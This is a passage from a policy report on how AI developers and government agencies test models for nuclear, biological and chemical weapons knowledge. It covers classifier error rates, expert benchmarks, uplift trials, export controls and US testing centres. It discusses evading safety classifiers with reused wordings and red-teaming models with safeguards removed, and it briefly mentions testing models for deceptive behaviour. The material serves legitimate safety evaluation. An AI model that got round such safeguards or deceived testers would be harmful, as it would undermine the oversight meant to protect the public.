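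A classifier that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise some in wider use. One that wrongly flags 2% of benign prompts has about a 5% chance of handling 150 of them without a mistake. Statisticians usually rule out only rates that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so a clean run of 150 is consistent with any rate up to about 2%. With 80 benign prompts, the limit rises to about 3.7%, which would mean 37,000 false alarms in the million conversations. To show that the rate was below 0.01%, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 benign prompts without a mistake.

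The true rate may be far lower than 3.7%. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real conversations, which supply many more harmless examples than the test did. But it gives no false-alarm rate for those conversations. Its experience with news from the Middle East also shows that real users ask things the artificial prompts did not cover.

A second check can make even a mediocre first one useful. If Anthropic's summarising tool dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true ones, about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms at the 1% rate would remain, along with 90 of the 95 true ones. This assumes that the second tool does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic when both work from the same conversation. The response to an alarm also matters, because sending a harmless conversation to another automated check does little harm, while blocking a student's nuclear engineering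 coursework does real harm.

Anyone seeking substantial help would probably need more than one conversation, so a classifier that misses 5% of concerning conversations may miss a smaller share of these users. If the misses were independent, a user who had three concerning conversations would go undetected about once in 8,000 times. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because someone who finds a wording that gets past the classifier can use it again.

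### How much a chatbot's nuclear knowledge matters

A sceptic might say that none of this effort is worthwhile, because a state can build a bomb without a chatbot, as all nine nuclear-armed countries did. A state could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where Anthropic's classifier would not screen the conversation. The classifier therefore offers little protection against a government.

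Testing what a model knows could still be useful. Allison and Herzog worry that more governments might come to see a weapons programme as feasible, and that risk depends on how good a model's advice is. The NNSA's red-teaming could help assess the advice, even if a classifier could do nothing about the risk.

For terrorists and other non-state groups, the objection concerns access to nuclear material. Case Lackner and Kara accept that such a group might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. If so, keeping a model from repeating that information would achieve little, and guards, fences and computer security at nuclear sites matter much more. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the industry body for frontier developers, suggests that testing and strengthening those protections may be a better focus than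 the models.

But a model might also help someone get nuclear material. In workshops during 2025, nuclear security experts and AI developers considered whether AI could help someone steal material or sabotage a plant. They were most concerned that a model could draw conclusions from large amounts of public information about nuclear sites. Nuclear regulators publish a great deal for transparency, and until recently few people had the time or expertise to put it all together. Some of the experts doubted that this ability was new, since older software can also search many documents.

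Developers can only partly avoid the problem of weapons secrets by studying theft and sabotage instead. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this approach avoids the problem because theft and sabotage come before any work on a weapon. But its research update also says that information about site vulnerabilities and security procedures is often sensitive or classified, which makes it hard to design tests or decide what counts as a dangerous result. The approach still helps because operators and regulators already know the weaknesses of their own sites, so they could judge a model's answers without telling the company what those weaknesses are.

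Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus on preventing the later steps toward a weapon. That seems right for groups that lack nuclear material, but less reassuring when the threat is a government that can make its own.

### Who can check the result

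Secret testing is hard for outsiders to verify because independent experts cannot see the NNSA's findings or examine its list of indicators. According to Anthropic, even the NNSA checked the classifier against artificial prompts, and the evidence about real conversations came from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the public should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

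Some of the secrecy is justified. Publishing the indicators would show people what to avoid saying, and publishing the red-team findings might reveal which of a model's answers about weapons were correct. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which describes the industry body's work on shared threat models and tests, says the Forum will release material only after domain experts have reviewed it, because of the risk of spreading dangerous information.

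But Anthropic could publish more without helping anyone build or hide anything. It could give the number of benign prompts in the test and the false-alarm rate on real conversations, and say whether the final prompts were new. A second group of cleared experts, perhaps from a different laboratory, could repeat the red-teaming and announce only whether it agreed with the first. The public would then be relying on more than one institution, though it still could not judge the evidence directly.

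The opposite worry is that companies learn too much. In the classifier project, the risk was probably small because Anthropic received a list that the NNSA had prepared for sharing. Work unrelated to safety testing creates a larger exposure. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for secret Restricted Data. It was the first cloud authorised across the agency to process such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

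The Genesis Mission is a White House initiative, led by the Department of Energy, that applies AI to the government's classified datasets. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the NNSA's administrator writes that it will help improve warhead designs, among other things. Ending the safety tests would therefore do little to keep commercial technology away from nuclear secrets. The risk of a leak depends more on whether company staff can see the data and whether a model trains on it. A model that runs on an isolated network and is not trained on the data there does not carry secrets back to the public version.

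These projects also make the NNSA a less detached judge. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said at an Amazon event that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and has to keep up with industry. An agency that depends on companies' models for its own work may be reluctant to call one of those models dangerous. The companies, in turn, want government contracts. Nothing suggests that either consideration changed a finding, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the findings are secret.

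### What other developers can do

OpenAI works with the same laboratories, mainly to support research. By August 2025 its reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that had moved to a classified network earlier that year (NNSA, 2025). OpenAI describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The researchers try the models on problems from their own work and report back on the answers. This shows how useful the models are to weapons scientists, but not what they would reveal to an outsider.

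OpenAI has also done some safety work with Los Alamos, but on biological weapons. When it announced its partnership with the national laboratories, OpenAI said it expected wider collaboration on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to follow. That stated expectation is weaker evidence than Anthropic's account of finished work.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These were for military uses of AI, though they are also easy to mistake for nuclear risk testing. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to let the US government's AI testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, examine their models for national security risks before release.

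A developer that wants proper nuclear testing could hire people with security clearances. OpenAI already has cleared researchers, who advise the laboratories on AI safety and help review the laboratories' use of its models. Cleared employees can hear why a laboratory is worried, but they cannot explain it to uncleared colleagues. A chief executive might have to delay a valuable model on the word of one employee who is not allowed to give reasons. Small companies may have no one suitable, and foreign nationals, who make up a large part of the AI workforce, generally cannot get a US clearance.

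Testing inside a national laboratory lets experts use classified questions and compare the answers with real weapons data, and Venado shows that a commercial model can run on a classified network. But the developer has to trust the laboratory with its model, and both sides need enough time. Anthropic's pilot took ten months to cover two versions of Claude. A test that slow cannot guide release decisions at a company with a new model every few months, unless the laboratory has staff and equipment ready before the model arrives.

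Shareable indicators reach more companies with less effort. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. A company could then look for worrying conversations without holding any secrets. But indicators help only developers that can see their users' conversations, so they cannot be used to monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. They also need updating, because the original list drew on red-teaming of models from 2024. And the NNSA could not share them freely with developers abroad, because the NPT bans helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons.

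A developer would do best to combine laboratory testing, which can show whether a model knows something dangerous, with indicators that help the developer notice when someone asks for it. Staff with security clearances could share conclusions between the laboratory and the developer, even if they could not share the details.

All of these arrangements depend on the government and the company staying on good terms. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. The dispute put the testing partnership in doubt, even though it was not about nuclear testing.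 Anthropic could keep running a classifier it had already built, but it would need the NNSA's help to learn whether a newer model needed a different one.

The ATOMIC Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced in July 2026, would make the testing less dependent on goodwill by requiring developers to provide secure access and technical information, with protection for their trade secrets. The Department of Energy would set up a seven-year programme drawing on the national laboratories. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the programme would test whether advanced models could generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their own protections or behave deceptively. The department would report to Congress within a year and annually after that.

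The bill would cover only companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. That would spare small firms the expense, but Zhang and Henderson point out that the largest developers can already talk to the government informally. Smaller companies are less likely to have those contacts, and they may one day train a model with more nuclear weapons knowledge than they can legally check.

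## Testing for biological risk when the knowledge is scattered

Anthropic took Claude to the NNSA to test it for nuclear weapons knowledge, but a developer testing for biological weapons knowledge has no single agency to go to. The expertise is mostly unclassified but scattered, so the developer has to decide whom to ask, and no authority confirms that it asked the right people.

Anthropic drew on four outside organisations for its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. It developed some tests with the non-profit SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science, and used another from Dyno Therapeutics, which applies AI to gene therapy. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, also questioned the model.

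The lack of classification makes some of this work easier. A company can pay a virologist to write test questions, keep the answers on its own computers and hire a second virologist to check them. The experts can then tell the engineers exactly why an answer is wrong, which a Los Alamos scientist could not do for a question about warheads. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that governments still know more about who might attempt an attack.

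### Questions written by experts

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large trial with human participants. A developer can then run the set on each new model for a fraction of the cost of creating it.

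SecureBio's widely used Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists supply the problems, the answers and a human score for comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the test has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%.

Strict scoring helps explain why the expert average is only 22%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists four to ten statements and that the test-taker must identify every correct one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get only 21% of seven-statement questions right (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), while someone who is right about 92% of the time would get 56% right. The large gap between the virologists and Mythos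 Preview may therefore come from a much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements.

A low score on a question test is more informative than a high one. If a model still lacks certain knowledge after testers have given it good tools and prompts, it probably can't pass that knowledge on to anyone. SecureBio considers this one of the main uses of such tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, find high scores much harder to interpret because the questions leave out much of what makes real laboratory work difficult.

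Scores also depend on which questions a developer uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full virology test and uses only the 107 that need no images. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on questions with images, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

### Long tasks and expert judgement

A fixed set of questions cannot reveal help that nobody thought to ask for. Relman, the Stanford microbiologist, found that the chatbot he tested gave him steps he had not asked about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). An expert in a long conversation can notice such additions and ask about them.

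Anthropic's specialists rated the uplift from Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insight that few experts could provide. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign that a model could help with known weapons. For novel weapons, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts.

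The specialists also described how the model failed. It produced complicated plans rather than simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and tended to elaborate on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. A multiple-choice score would not reveal these failures. But the ratings are opinions, and no comparison group did the same work without AI. Several evaluators concluded that the model helped most with subjects the user knew little about, and one of them cautioned that people outside their own field may simply miss its mistakes.

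Developers can automate some tests of long tasks. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two that cover the design of a complex virology process from start to finish, above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. But when biologists used the same model to write a full protocol, every protocol contained errors that would have made the procedure fail.

### Trials that compare people with and without AI

Those biologists were in a controlled trial of uplift. In such trials, experts contribute the task, the marking scheme and usually the grading. In an earlier trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that Deloitte graded the plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those who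 had only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. The institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with reporting such a trial.

The Mythos Preview trial used biologists with PhDs but no weapons background. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked 18 critical points where an error would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet.

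Going from 6.6 errors to 4.3 looks like modest progress, since both protocols would fail. But the chance of an error-free protocol can rise much faster than the average number of errors falls. If errors were independent and equally likely at all 18 points, the chances would be:

| Average critical errors | Chance of a protocol with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
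| 1.8 (Anthropic's threshold) | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because a person who misunderstands one step often gets related steps wrong too. Still, they show how models could improve for several generations without producing a usable protocol, then produce many within the next one or two. SecureBio warns of similar jumps and points to coding agents, which people adopted very quickly once they were good enough for real work. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult even for experts.

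Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, each with or without AI. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, compared with an expert average of 22.2%. With AI, they also outscored the experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology.

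In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI multiplied novices' overall odds of answering correctly by 4.16. They report this odds ratio as novices being 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, not 21%. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

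However, the written results depend on how well only ten people used AI, and they often used it badly. AI models working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice as much as novices with AI, so the novices must have rejected or never obtained many correct answers. The trial also raised doubts about safeguards, since 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them, though some may have had trouble without mentioning it.

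### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI also helps novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

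Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Staff provided safety training but no technical instruction, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on the design.

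| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Four people with AI and five without it succeeded at all three core tasks, the trial's main measure.

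Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, and its members learned to grow cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined data from all tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparisons.

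A trial can also miss uplift because its tasks are too easy. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no benefit from AI, but the people with only the internet did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for AI to improve the results.

### Why the trials disagree

Both trials used many of the same mid-2025 models, so the age of the models doesn't explain why novices gained a lot in the computer-based trial but little in the laboratory trial. Part of the answer is that an expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong and explain it to the model. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone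 do a physical task teaches things that text does not.

But participants struggled with more than the manual work. One task required them to choose pieces of DNA from a collection, which a computer can do, before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the physical work.

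*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reexamined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Many people had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The true figure for all participants might be lower, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work, but the models' wrong advice clearly held some people back. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

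Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. But few participants in either group succeeded in assembling DNA or producing the virus. Some skills may be easier to learn than experts assumed, but the trial does not show that all are.

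If bad advice was a major obstacle in 2025, better models will have reduced it. The laboratory result is therefore weak reassurance about the models people use now.

Repeating such a trial for every model would be impractical. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last session, and SecureBio expects researchers to manage a large laboratory study perhaps once a year. SecureBio suggests finding the mistakes that mattered in one laboratory trial and turning them into cheap tests for later models. Rodriguez and colleagues did something close to this. Their method would still miss new mistakes, and it assumes that a person who gets better advice will follow it.

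### Tests that companies set for themselves

Tests quickly become too easy for new models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview report omits the biological and chemical tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, meaning that it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish better models. On the virology test, Anthropic's threshold for notable capability is still the expert average of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored more than twice that, so Mythos Preview's passing score provides little new information. Harder tests would help, but experts need time to write them, and each new test has less of a track record than the one it replaces.

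Companies also decide which tests to run and what the results mean, even though they have commercial reasons to play down danger. Ho and Berg compared eight companies in June 2025 and found ten biological evaluations reported by Anthropic for Claude Opus 4, four by OpenAI for o3 and o4-mini, and none by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Even a company that reports a lot may rely on the judgement of a few people. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, agreed with Anthropic that this later model probably could not replace the expertise needed to make a novel weapon. But the reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have done the most important evaluations, and only three had assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outsiders an early version of the model to examine for other risks, but it disclosed no such review for biology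 or chemistry.

A developer can give up some of that control by using Dyno's test. Dyno grades AI models on an unpublished biological design task, using the same marking scheme it has applied to 57 human participants since 2018. Anthropic cannot adjust the human scores or train a model on published answers, but it still decides how much computing time its model gets. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times more resources. If they are right, the test may have understated the model's ability.

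Some reports also leave out details that readers need to understand a score. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic took 25% as the score of people with only the internet and considered a fivefold improvement a sign of significant additional risk. That improvement would require a score of 125%, but Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went above 100%, and the marking scheme was not public. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already called for trials with clear controls and realistic conditions.

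The lack of hands-on work is the hardest problem for companies to fix. Most trials end with a written plan, and even the laboratory trials supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Anthropic concedes that writing a plan is an imperfect substitute for carrying it out, but argues that written plans still show whether AI could help a non-expert more than the internet does. It also helped fund, through the Frontier Model Forum, Active Site's trial. Ho and Berg find the existing evidence weak, but think Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger.

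### Unclassified knowledge can still be hazardous

Developers say less about their biological tests partly because a good test can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A realistic question about a weapon reveals where an obstacle lies, and the answer reveals how to get past it. SecureBio accepts that the most realistic tests may have to stay private, which would prevent most outsiders from checking them, and suggests sharing them with selected auditors.

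That reason applies to only some of what companies withhold. Ho and Berg note that developers often don't say who did the red-teaming or how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full capabilities. An attacker would learn very little from either.

US law treats nuclear weapons design as secret by default, but biology teams largely have to judge for themselves what is safe to publish. Zhang and colleagues published overall results and left out operational detail. Active Site asked its advisory board to weigh the risks of publishing, and the board approved the paper. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. An industry body therefore had a say in whether a study of its members' products was published, though nothing suggests that the funders' representatives influenced the findings.

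Training and testing can also give many people access to models without their usual protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A specialist testing for biological risk may need an unfiltered model, but tens of thousands of other people probably do not.

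International law limits how realistic a test can be. *Bio hazards* explains that making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Microsoft researchers designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to check whether they could evade the screening that DNA sellers use. The researchers were warned that others might interpret making the sequences as weapons development, so they made none. Their work could therefore show a weakness in the screening, but not whether the designs would function.

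### Export controls on a conversation between colleagues

In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that export controls meant to stop biological weapons from spreading can obstruct the tests that developers run for the same purpose. Under these rules, even colleagues at the same company may not be free to discuss a result. The Commerce Department controls unpublished knowledge about producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department has stricter rules for biological agents designed or modified for military use.

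Both sets of rules treat sharing information with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If an American tester in San Francisco shows a Canadian colleague a model's answer about a controlled pathogen, the company may need a licence. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so the problem could arise several times in a single evaluation.

The rules exempt published information, which includes much of biology. But the exemption does not cover a company's confidential test results, and, as in nuclear law, the rules may still apply when a model combines public facts in a new way.

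A licence can take a month or more, while companies often try to finish their tests in weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a developer then has to delay the model, exclude foreign experts or risk a penalty. The Commerce Department's rules can solve part of the problem because they allow many disclosures to citizens of 43 countries without a licence. The State Department exempts some exports to Canada, Britain and Australia, but not information about biological agents. Both departments can approve repeated disclosures over several years, which would help a company that knows in advance which experts it will use.

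Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a company abandoning a test or the government punishing a tester. The best evidence that the problem arises in practice comes from OpenAI, which told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, but this request is narrow and concerns work that the government wants companies to do.

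Abolishing the export controls would remove one reason for companies to test models before release, because a developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled information to a foreign user. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guidance and narrow exceptions for approved organisations, with records that the government can inspect. Developers would then still have that reason to test, and could use the best available experts.

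### Models that design biology

Most of these tests concern general chatbots, which explain things in words. Biological design models instead predict or generate biological structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Evo models generate genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria.

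A trial with novices would reveal little about such a model, because the danger is that it might help an expert make something worse than anything found in nature. To find out whether it could, testers would eventually have to make and study what it designs, which the Microsoft researchers avoided. Testers can use harmless designs instead, as the Stanford and Arc researchers did with viruses that attack bacteria, but success with those doesn't prove that the model could design a human pathogen.

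The makers of these models are often academic groups with no safety team, no paid red-teamers and no agreement with a government testing centre. Their models can also be fairly small, so a rule that applies only to companies training the largest models may not cover them.

The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to separate. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, warn that AI coding agents could help people modify biological models or build harmful ones, and so bypass safeguards. On Dyno's design task, Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants, although Anthropic did not build it specifically for biology. A developer that tests only what its chatbot can explain may therefore miss what the chatbot can design or what other tools it can operate.

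Britain has started to bring some of the scattered groups together. A government announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mainly in computing, model access and technical support. Other partners include Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, which makes AI models for biology. The lab will also work with universities and public agencies, but its first projects are to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines and treatments, so a university group that has just built a powerful design model may still have nobody assigned to test it.

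## Government testing centres as the meeting point

Neither a cleared physicist at Los Alamos nor a virologist at a university can test an unreleased model until the developer provides it. A government testing centre can negotiate that access on behalf of many agencies and call in their specialists when a model arrives. If five developers made separate agreements with ten agencies, they would need 50 agreements. With a testing centre, they would need 15, one for each developer and one for each agency.

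The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name appeared around the time of a September order in which President Trump told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The centre's role has changed less. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main government contact for testing and leads unclassified evaluations of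 capabilities that may threaten national security.

### From a signed agreement to feedback

Five developers have agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the government renegotiated the two older agreements to match its new priorities.

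In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed what an agreement between a government testing centre and an AI developer provides. The centre gets access to models before and after release, and shares its results with the developer in confidence. The developer waives its terms of service, which usually forbid users from breaking a model's safeguards, as red-teamers must try to do.

After signing, the developer hands over a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. The centre then draws on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs, for people who know what to ask the model. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, in November 2024, as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories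 also joined, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its remit includes nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divided the testing between the Commerce and Energy departments in August 2024. Commerce negotiates with companies for access on behalf of both departments. Energy, which includes the NNSA, leads all nuclear and radiological tests, classified or not. Commerce leads unclassified tests for chemical, biological and cyber threats, though Energy can also run its own chemical and biological tests, both classified and unclassified. This division probably explains why NIST's March presentation listed cyber, chemical and biological tests for the centre but no nuclear ones.

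Under these arrangements, a developer could submit one model for testing in two places. Biologists from several agencies would test it on an unclassified network, and laboratory scientists would test its knowledge of weapons design on a classified one. The Department of Energy could then share the classified results with Department of Commerce staff who had security clearances and a need to know. The centre would pass on what it could to the developer, whose engineers would adjust the safeguards.

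Feedback on nuclear tests of AI models is likely to be vaguer than feedback on biological ones, but specialists can still prepare something useful, as the NNSA did with its list of indicators for Anthropic.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers kept sharing valuable models with a body that could not compel them to, which is good evidence that voluntary access works. But the total combines tests from before and after release, and NIST has not said how many tested for weapons knowledge or led a developer to change a model.

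The arrangement between the departments is also fragile. The memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits no money or staff. It was to last five years, but either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

### A chemistry test built with government specialists

One public product of the centre's work is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with the centre to test how models handle chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to Sehwag's *Introducing DualChem* (2026), government specialists helped set its scope and choose the types of question. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

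DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts assembled them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are ones an honest chemist might ask, whereas most earlier safety tests used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise from the wording alone.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. They often judged the seriousness of a question differently from the experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered.

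A high answer rate is not necessarily a failure, because refusing every such question would make a model useless to chemists. It is more troubling that the researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. Two models could each refuse 60 of the 600 questions, one refusing the 60 that experts consider most dangerous and the other refusing 60 at random. Their refusal rates would be the same, but the second model would inconvenience chemists while offering little protection.

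The accuracy figures measure the models' knowledge of chemistry, but not how much uplift the models provide. DualChem's main contribution is therefore its comparison of a model's caution with an expert's, which a developer without chemical weapons specialists could not make on its own.

Scale has kept the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training. Outsiders must therefore rely on its account of the results, and Scale has a commercial interest in government testing. Max Fenkell, who leads its policy work, told FedScoop that the company could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about. The first test appeared in October 2026, 20 months after Scale and the centre signed their research agreement. Later tests may be quicker to build, but the rules on Restricted Data would complicate a nuclear version.

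### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

They had to create a classified benchmarking process for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps secure government systems. The director must first consult White House and cybersecurity officials.

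Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can use it to find out whether its model is covered, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose those partners together.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin as early as 1 September. Testers could have two months before public release, but only if they kept their access after the partners got the model.

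Nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or clearance before release. Congress could still create one by law.

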